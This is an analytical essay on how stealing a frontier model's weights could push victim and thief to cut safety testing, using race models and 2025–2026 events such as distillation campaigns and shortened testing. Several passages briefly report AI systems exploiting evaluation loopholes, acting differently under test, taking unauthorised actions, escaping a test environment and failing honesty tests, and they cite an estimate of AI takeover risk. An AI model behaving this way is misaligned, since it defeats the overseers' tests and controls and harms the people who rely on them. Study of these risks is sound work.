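# How the theft of a frontier AI model could erode safety on both sides of a race

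## What a thief gains and what the victim loses

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies train such models, and the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each to develop. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computer chips can run the model and alter it.

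A frontier AI model is worth stealing, and its theft could hurt more than the owner's profits. A developer that has lost its advantage may want to release its next model sooner, with less safety testing. A rival that has gained a powerful model may want to use it quickly, before a newer one makes it obsolete. Here, "the victim" means the developer, and also its government where the government decides how to respond. "The thief" means the state, company or criminal group that holds the copy and can run it.

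### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 independent experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Claims about how a theft would affect safety therefore rest on reasoning, expert judgement and events that partly resemble one.

Weights have leaked, though. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting them counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta, in 2023, and from the French company Mistral, in early 2024. A leak onto the open internet gives the model to everybody, whereas a rival who steals it may keep it secret. Intruders and insiders have also targeted information closely related to the weights. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping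 the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* lists a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed design details, and criminal charges in 2024 against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets. A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without the weights, by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

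Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026 that come closer to the theft of a frontier model. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. A Chinese summary of the company's notice, 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, specifies unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. Neither report mentions a frontier model. The motive also doesn't fit a race between developers, since Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first breach to a known criminal group that was after money.

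The lack of a confirmed frontier case offers little comfort, because confirmation requires a victim that notices the theft and says so. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study of weights, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that governments often classify what intruders took and that companies often play it down. Defences were also thin when outsiders last described them. RAND's security scale runs from level one, which stops amateurs, to level five, which is meant to stop a state that has made the target a priority. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a specialist, informally guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were somewhere between levels two and three.

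### What a copy gives and what it leaves out

A thief would want a model's weights because they contain the results of everything expensive that went into making it, which RAND lists as computing power, training data, and researchers' many algorithmic improvements. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure that existed before training began. It is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words.

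Customers of a closed model normally have no access to its weights. They send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back, and the developer can watch the traffic, refuse requests and close accounts. The developer can do none of this with a copy that runs on someone else's machines. The stolen copy still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse, but a thief can train those refusals away. The owner also can't recall the copy. Bengio and colleagues compare a stolen model to one whose developer has deliberately published the weights, but theft is worse because a legitimate developer has a reputation, customers and courts to worry about, and a thief may have none of these.

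A stolen model does not come with chips. A thief with few of them can run the model for selected purposes, such as hacking or weapons research, but cannot offer it to millions of users or train a successor of the same size. Banerjee argues in a short forum post that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the hardware and the economies of scale. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that beats everything on the market for its price.

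The thief also doesn't get the people who built the model, or what they know. Thiergart treats the victim's algorithmic secrets as a separate target, even harder to guard than the weights because a secret may be a couple of lines of code. A thief who takes both the weights and the secrets is much better placed than one who takes the weights alone. But even that thief doesn't get the victim's next model, which may be months into training, or the corrections the victim will go on making to the current one.

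How much a thief gains depends on what it could have had anyway. Nevo suggested in 2024 that a stolen model might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That estimate now looks high for the theft of a model already on sale, since Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the best models that anyone can download, at least on prominent benchmarks. A thief that already builds good models gains even less. The estimate makes more sense for unreleased models, which developers use internally while testing continues, and The Cipher Brief considers these the main target for that reason.

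### What the victim loses

A company still has its model's weights after a thief copies them. Its service keeps running, its customers may notice nothing, and its researchers carry on with the next model. But the company loses exclusive control of the model, and with it its lead, the number of months it was ahead of its nearest rival in capability.

The theft erases the victim's lead immediately, but most of the reasons for that lead remain. If the victim was ahead because it had more chips and better researchers, it still has them and will start to pull ahead again. A small calculation shows how slowly. The numbers are illustrative, but the starting lead is within the seven to ten months that The Cipher Brief gave in 2025 for the United States over China.

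Suppose the victim leads by eight months, measured in months of its own progress, and the rival's research moves at three quarters of the victim's speed. Without a theft, the lead grows to eleven months over the following year. If the rival steals the victim's newest model and can run it at once, the lead drops to zero. After *t* months, the lead is then (1 − *r*) × *t* months, where *r* is the rival's research speed as a share of the victim's. With *r* at three quarters, the victim is three months ahead after a year and needs 32 months to regain its eight-month lead.

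The stolen model may also speed up the thief's own research. The Cipher Brief argues that an internal model built to automate AI research, or to generate training data, could help a rival make its own next generation, and that the rival could distil a large stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips. Nobody has measured this effect, but the calculation is very sensitive to the thief's speed. If the stolen model lifts the thief from three quarters of the victim's speed to nine tenths, the victim's lead after a year is a little over one month, and full recovery takes 80 months, a very long time in this field.

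### Safety margins and the race to the bottom

A lead matters for safety because it can give a developer time for extra precautions. A developer's safety margin is the testing, safeguards and waiting it maintains beyond the minimum it needs to deploy a model. A developer with an eight-month lead can use three of those months for extra testing and still release first. Without a lead, it risks falling behind its rival with each month of extra testing. In a race to the bottom, each side cuts its margin because the other has done so, or because it expects the other to.

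Evaluations are systematic assessments of what a model can do and how it fails, including whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In red-teaming, people play the attacker and look for weaknesses, often by searching for inputs that make the model misbehave. Depending on the results, the developer then adds protections, such as retraining the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models before release in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

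Much of this work has to happen in sequence, which is one reason it takes time. Testers need a finished or nearly finished model, engineers need the testers' findings to repair it, and the repaired model has to be tested again. Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release. A good result from a quick test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and a developer has to test more thoroughly to be as confident as before.

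### How a theft differs from an ordinary race

Developers race each other even without theft, and much of the theory about safety in such races was written for ordinary competitors. A theft changes the race in three ways.

After a theft, both sides hold the same model and share its flaws. In an ordinary race, each competitor builds its own system, and one may lack the other's flaws. A trick that defeats the safeguards on the thief's copy will probably also work on the victim's public service, and the thief can search for such tricks in private for as long as it likes. Bengio and colleagues describe a milder version of this danger, in which attackers study published weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Like developers who build on published weights, the thief would also inherit the model's unintended flaws, including any ability to get around monitoring, but with less documentation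 and nobody to ask. If the victim's tests missed a dangerous tendency, two organisations are now running a model that has it. The copies start out identical, and they share fewer flaws as each side retrains its own.

The victim may not know that anything is missing. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, attackers hid a backdoor in software updates that some 18,000 organisations installed, then broke into more than 200 selected targets, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that by one estimate the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access. A victim in that position would plan its testing around a lead that no longer existed. A victim that wrongly suspects a theft might instead rush to stay ahead of a rival that has nothing. The thief cannot be sure whether the victim has noticed, and any open use of the model might give the theft away. The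 Cipher Brief warns that foreign hackers could come to know more about a company's unreleased models than the company's own government does. A theft can also reduce uncertainty, because a victim that establishes exactly which file was stolen knows what its rival's best model can do, which it could only guess in an ordinary race.

The thief can also come back. Fireworks was breached a second time less than three weeks after it discovered the first breach. One breach used stolen internal credentials and the other came through an outside cloud provider. Fireworks has not said who was behind the second, according to Claims Journal, so the case shows that one target can be breached twice in quick succession, but not that the same thief returned. In the calculation above, where the thief's research runs at three quarters of the victim's speed, stealing the newest model once a year would keep the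 victim's lead from ever exceeding three months. If the victim sped up until the thief's research ran at half its speed, its lead would reach six months between thefts, but the next theft would erase that too. A victim that expects this has less reason to speed up, because the thief would share the benefit. The risk of repeated theft is also a reason to pursue deterrence alongside better security. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needs, and a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets came first in importance.

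## Why the victim may shorten its safety testing

Nobody has publicly documented how a developer behaves after a rival steals its frontier model. Developers' own arguments and formal models give some reason to expect shorter testing. In both, a lead gives a developer time for safety work, and a theft would take that time away.

### The lead as time for safety

In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes that the United States and its allies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It estimated the lead in May 2026 at several months or more. Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers caught up or nearly caught up, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models quickly and skip prudent safety measures. It adds that governments might also delay regulation for fear of falling behind.

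Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since the policies it recommends, such as tighter controls on chip exports, would hold back its competitors. In the scenario it prefers, the lead is still growing in 2028, and the "breathing room" is for democracies to set rules and norms. That isn't quite a proposal to use up the lead on safety work, since a developer that used four months of its lead for extra testing would end up with a smaller lead. This matters for the whole argument, because if the victim would never have used its lead for safety, losing the lead doesn't reduce its safety work.

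The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does want the US to use its lead. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* is about pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. The group estimates that the US lead is about four to eight months, but that the catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped advancing, is about a year. Catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models and using American algorithms, and a halt would cut off the supply of new ones.

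The group also uses illustrative numbers to show how the time could reduce risk. It supposes that developers going at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take over along the way. If outside assessors capped each company's risk, the chance might fall to around 40% with the United States still ahead. But if a rival stole the newest weights and had enough chips to run them, it would no longer need a year to catch up.

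Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts safety plans by the time available for them: ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company has only its own lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a draft plan for a company in roughly that last position. The company would stop at a chosen level of capability and use most of its lead for safety work, keeping a little in reserve. The plan assumes managers who would accept a delay of several months, though its authors expect real companies to act much less reasonably. Even a company with such managers couldn't follow the plan if a theft left it with no lead.

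### A model of the pressure

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, reflecting how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins by building its AI first. That AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

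A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If another team wins and succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that, on average, the winner gets *s* and a loser gets (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

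Now suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is then roughly what it can expect to get. If it concedes, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. Undercutting therefore pays when

*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, or, rearranged, *s* > *D*/*e*.

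The leader can keep its safety level as high as *D*/*e* without tempting the follower to undercut it. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the result is

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*),

which is the formula in both papers. Armstrong and colleagues describe the way there as a ratchet. Each team trims its precautions a little in response to the other, until neither gains by trimming further. This is a race to the bottom that stops above the bottom if the leader is far enough ahead.

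The advantage *D* is measured in units of safety, not months. With an advantage of 0.6, a leader with a safety level of 0.6 would tie with a follower that took no precautions.

Suppose *e* is 0.8 and the victim starts with an advantage of 0.6. Its safety level is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.15. Conceding is worth 0.2 × 0.75, also 0.15, so the follower gains nothing by competing. A theft then reduces the advantage to 0.1. Some advantage remains because the victim still has its chips, its researchers and its next model. If the victim stayed at 0.75, the thief could win with a safety level just under 0.65, which is worth far more to it than the 0.15 it gets by conceding. To remove the temptation, the victim has to lower its safety to 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13, which raises the chance of disaster from 25% to about 87%.

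The table gives the leader's safety level for other advantages, and for a milder rivalry.

| Leader's advantage *D* | Safety level if *e* = 0.8 | Safety level if *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

A theft might also increase enmity, though Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this. If enmity (*e*) doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 while the advantage fell from 0.6 to 0.1, safety would drop from 1 to 0.13. Most of that drop comes from the smaller advantage, since safety would have fallen to 0.25 even if enmity had stayed the same.

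### Why knowing about the theft matters

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. They drew each team's capability at random and compared this case with races in which teams know only their own capability or know everyone's. With two teams, enmity of 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a chance of disaster of about 38% if the teams know neither capability, 63% if each knows only its own and 59% if each knows both.

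Learning the rival's capability as well as one's own can reduce the danger slightly, as the figures of 63% and 59% show. The abstract's statement that danger grows the more teams know is therefore too strong, and the body of the paper acknowledges cases where it does not.

Ignorance helps because a team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation, which is 0.625 in this example. A leader that knows its advantage can choose a higher level if it is more than 0.5 ahead, but has to choose a lower one if its rival is closer. The leader's advantage is below 0.5 in three quarters of random draws, so knowledge lowers safety more often than it raises it.

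A theft provides this kind of knowledge. Once the thief has evaluated the stolen model and the victim has worked out which model was stolen, both know that the gap is small. The victim has a new reason to cut its testing only if it discovers or suspects a theft.

### How well the model fits real developers

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the journal version of the model, makes its practical lessons conditional on the results holding up in "more realistic models", which would have to add a lot.

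The game ends after the teams choose once and one of them wins. A real victim can test one release less and the next one more, and it can rebuild its lead in between. *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a 2022 draft, models some of this by having two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up with or overtake the other.

Real races also seldom give everything to whoever arrives first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that each month of head start improves a developer's odds of winning the main commercial prize. A developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Applying the same odds to two developers, one extra month of speed adds about 1.5 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning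 if it is a year ahead, and about 1.9 points if the two are level. By that calculation, losing a one-year lead increases the reward for speed by about a fifth. This puts some pressure on the developer to move faster, but much less than a fall in safety from 0.75 to 0.13 suggests. Gan's numbers are also illustrative, because he set the value of a head start so that developers in his model would race at a speed he had assumed.

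Another doubtful assumption is that safety always slows a team down. In the score *c* − *s*, each unit of extra safety sets a team back by the same amount. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. Two percent of a year is about a week, so a victim would gain little by skipping that work. The estimate does not cover the months of deliberate delay that the AI Futures Project has in mind, so it weakens the case that a victim would cut routine testing more than the case that it would cut long pauses. Some safety work may not slow a developer at all. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and a developer in a hurry has no reason to cut work that also improves its product.

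The model also leaves out customers, regulators and courts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested people's choices in a simplified race, lists regulation and reputation among the things its setting omits. A company that releases a dangerous model may lose customers who can easily switch. Regulators can set a minimum safety standard that applies however close a company's rival is. The voluntary accord that six American companies signed with the White House in September 2026 provides, as Gan describes it, for internal controls and outside audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit speed.

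Liability could let the victim keep a much higher safety level, but only if the thief expects to pay. Suppose whoever causes a disaster also pays a penalty worth half the value of winning. In the example above, the leader could then hold its safety level at 0.5 after the theft instead of 0.13, because the follower would expect to gain much less from undercutting it. But the follower is the thief, and a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group doesn't expect to pay damages. If it ignores the penalty, the victim faces the same threat of undercutting as it would without liability.

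Developers also don't always behave as the model predicts. Anthropic had strong competitors in 2026, but it still paused some of its training for several weeks that year after its AI agents took unauthorised actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The model is best used to show the direction of the pressure, not to forecast how much testing a victim would drop.

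### More competitors and limited resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. A victim of theft facing this trade-off might keep its testing schedule and still become less safe by moving researchers and chips from safety to its next model.

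In this model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as the number of firms grows. A theft may add a competitor if the thief could not have built a frontier model by itself, but it doesn't change the number if the thief was already in the race.

Models differ on whether an extra competitor makes a race more dangerous. It does in the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone knows everyone's capability. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, finds that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that further ones reduce the recklessness. It also finds that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. If that carries over to a theft, a careful victim could match the pace of a careless thief.

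Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet. Dziuda explained why in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Armstrong and colleagues' model can't produce this result because no outcome in it is worse than zero. The result means that a victim's managers might not slow down even if they were convinced the race had become too dangerous.

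More resources always bring AGI sooner, but they don't always make the race riskier. When there are few firms, each can also do more safety work. A government might therefore protect the victim's testing by giving the firm more chips after a theft, provided there are few serious competitors.

### Which tests more money can shorten

How much testing a victim has to give up depends on the kind of testing. Computers can run thousands of automated test questions at the same time. A company can hire more people to attack the model, and have its specialists in biology and cybersecurity work in parallel. A victim that has lost its lead can keep tests like these and finish them sooner if it is willing to spend more money and use more chips. Some safety research needs large amounts of computing power, as the AI Futures Project points out, and the victim also wants that power for its next model.

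Other work takes calendar time however much the developer spends, such as rounds of testing and repair that have to happen in sequence, or a trial that follows people's work with a model for six weeks. If such work takes up three months of a five-month testing programme, no budget can shorten the programme to less than three months.

Gan builds a similar limit into his model. He assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to it. Quadrupling that share makes learning only one and a half times as fast, so six months' worth of learning takes four months. Doubling the speed would require nine times the share, which from Gan's starting point of 5% is 45% of the developer's computing power. A company trying to win back its lead is unlikely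 to spare that much.

Better AI might not remove the limit either. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a draft plan in which human understanding is expected to become the bottleneck. Smarter systems could produce safety research faster, but the developer would have to hold them back until people understood the work well enough to check it. Hiring more testers also wouldn't speed up preparation outside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

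A victim under pressure would therefore probably start by cutting the slow work of long trials, repeated repairs and waiting before a wide release. This is an inference from how the work is organised, and no theft has provided evidence for or against it.

A theft also makes it less useful to give defenders a model before releasing it more widely. In April 2026 Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model, which is very good at finding software flaws, to selected partners. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Delaying wider release helps when defenders have the model and attackers don't. If a thief already has a copy, each week of delay keeps the model from other defenders while the thief can use it to attack. The victim then has a safety reason to share the model with more defenders sooner, although a full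 public release would also help other attackers. The theft gives the victim no safety reason to skip testing whether the model itself is safe.

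## What developers and governments did when a lead shrank

Rivals have narrowed American AI developers' lead several times since early 2025, partly by copying their models. If a smaller lead makes developers less careful, we would expect them to have shortened tests, moved releases forward or weakened safeguards after these episodes. None of the episodes was a theft of frontier weights, so they are only partial comparisons. The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb is a much older case, in which a government learned that a spy had given away its secrets.

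### Copying by distillation

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says the firms had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They wanted skills such as coding and mathematics, and the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They bought access through resellers that hid the real customer, and switched routes when a developer blocked one. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy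 called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Like a theft of weights, distillation gives a rival abilities it didn't develop and shrinks the victim's lead, but the rival gains much less. Toner, the head of a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, explained that distillation cannot take a whole model (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, often by supplying training data. Toner thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese firms keep up. The three agencies disagree, and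 call distillation the core of these firms' strategy.

The agencies may have had evidence that Toner lacked, but one of their claims can't be right as written. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025 and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January.

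A victim of distillation can also watch the copying as it happens. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Each public release gives the copier a new model to distill, so the victim has a reason not to hurry its releases, but a thief who can take unreleased weights doesn't have to wait for a release.

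### How the victims of distillation responded

Anthropic responded mainly by making Claude harder to copy. In October 2026, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data distillers could harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese account by 许, explains that the company concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning because copies trained on it perform better. Copies trained without the full reasoning are still far from useless. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a benchmark of software repairs, against 71.8% for a model trained on summaries of that reasoning.

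Anthropic's defences include software that detects and blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. They also include a limit on editing earlier parts of a conversation, because copiers had used such edits to get at the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the limit first applied to new accounts that connect other software to Claude, and then to all such accounts for the newest models. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It says it lost meaningful revenue by turning away copiers, whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens. Protecting its lead in this way did not require it to test Claude any less.

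Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with limits on how well it would help people build frontier models, partly to avoid helping developers who ignore its terms. The limits also disadvantaged honest users, and the software developer Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in which Anthropic said users would not be able to see them. After criticism, the company apologised within days and began sending flagged requests openly to an older model, according to WinBuzzer (2026). Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Such alterations might also mislead outside safety researchers, whose large batches of similar questions can look like a copier's, though this is an inference rather than a documented harm.

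Toner also worried that companies could use the fear of losing secrets as an excuse to withhold information about risk. The results of dangerous-capability tests, for instance, matter a great deal to the public but reveal little to competitors. If a company became more secretive about these results after a theft, outsiders would find it harder to notice that it was testing less.

The US government also concentrated on the copiers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that on 22 April 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to list firms that extract American models and to authorise sanctions against them. The White House sent its memo to federal agencies the next day. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese model company to the Entity List, its export blacklist, over the distillation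 allegations. Congress was still considering proposals to keep Chinese models out of federal systems. On 19 November a Commerce Department licensing requirement took effect that aims to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres.

These measures may have slowed the companies copying frontier models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, partly because of better defences against distillation. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

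The slowdown has limits. Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, that same month. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

The response to distillation shows that a victim can defend its lead by slowing the rival, without speeding up. Blocking accounts would not slow a thief that already has the weights, but restricting chips might, since the thief needs chips to run its copy.

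### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's testing times

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and many people called it a "Sputnik moment" for American AI, according to Just Security. Like a theft, the release suddenly made American developers' lead look smaller, but they learned of it at once, whereas a thief might keep its copy secret. Copying may also have helped shrink the lead, since the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1.

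About a week later, Sam Altman wrote on the social network X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The company released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but that release kept to an earlier schedule and was not a hurried reply to R1. Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks. He had also thanked the outside researchers who tested its safety.

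Stronger evidence of reduced testing came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but by 2025 sometimes had less than a week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the figures to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside.

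The reports disagree about which competitors made OpenAI hurry. City AM names Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, while TechBriefly points to DeepSeek and other developers that publish their weights. R1 can't have started the trend, because employees had already told The Washington Post in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week that spring. The decline from 2023 fits the idea that a smaller lead means less testing, but most of OpenAI's closest competitors then were American companies that had stolen nothing from it.

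Testing time can also fall by more than the amount of testing does. A cut from six months to one week is a drop of about 96%, but by 2025 OpenAI could run more automated tests in parallel, and a modest revision of a model it had already tested needs less work than GPT-4 did.

Developers don't routinely publish how many days they spend testing each model, so it is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI's testing times have risen or fallen since April 2025. Release decisions are easier to follow, and several in 2026 put caution ahead of speed.

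### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the releases of 2026

In June 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. It matched models such as Claude Opus 4.8 at multi-step tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns.

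GLM-5.2 strengthened the argument for looser controls that restricting American models mostly hurts defenders if attackers can get strong Chinese ones anyway. A security researcher told Axios that such limits could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate new threats. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for "cutting each other off". OpenAI had just made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more permissive. That fits the prediction that a developer under pressure will relax its safeguards, but Axios does not report that GLM-5.2 was the reason, and OpenAI may have wanted to help defenders.

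That same month, the government nevertheless asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, and wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI agreed to a staggered rollout, Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO*. This is relevant to theft because the side that loses a model can include its government, and here the government chose more caution while a rival was catching up.

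Moonshot's Kimi K3 put more pressure on American developers in July. It rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, and Moonshot published its weights. The security company Frontier Security found that K3 could escape from a test environment built by the British government's AI Security Institute, and that it lacked guardrails against hacking, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Anyone with enough chips can run K3 outside its developer's control, as they could a stolen model that had leaked onto the internet.

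K3 may also owe some of its ability to American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June, and Moonshot was exhibiting K3 by 18 July. Unless Moonshot had access before the public release, it collected and used that data in less than six weeks. This suggests that a developer can lose part of its lead to distillation within weeks of a launch.

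OpenAI's publicly known decisions after K3 were mostly cautious:

- On 18 August it announced more security, monitoring and alignment research, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.
- In late September it called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.
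- On 23 October it described new offline environments for training and testing, in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The post refers to "resuming" frontier training with stronger defences, so OpenAI had apparently interrupted at least some of it.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model in November. The clearest contrary case is GPT-6.1. OpenAI cancelled its release because of a bad test result, even though Moonshot had exhibited K3 about ten weeks earlier. But the decision may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems, since it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. Holding back a whole new generation while a rival sold an equally good model would have been harder.

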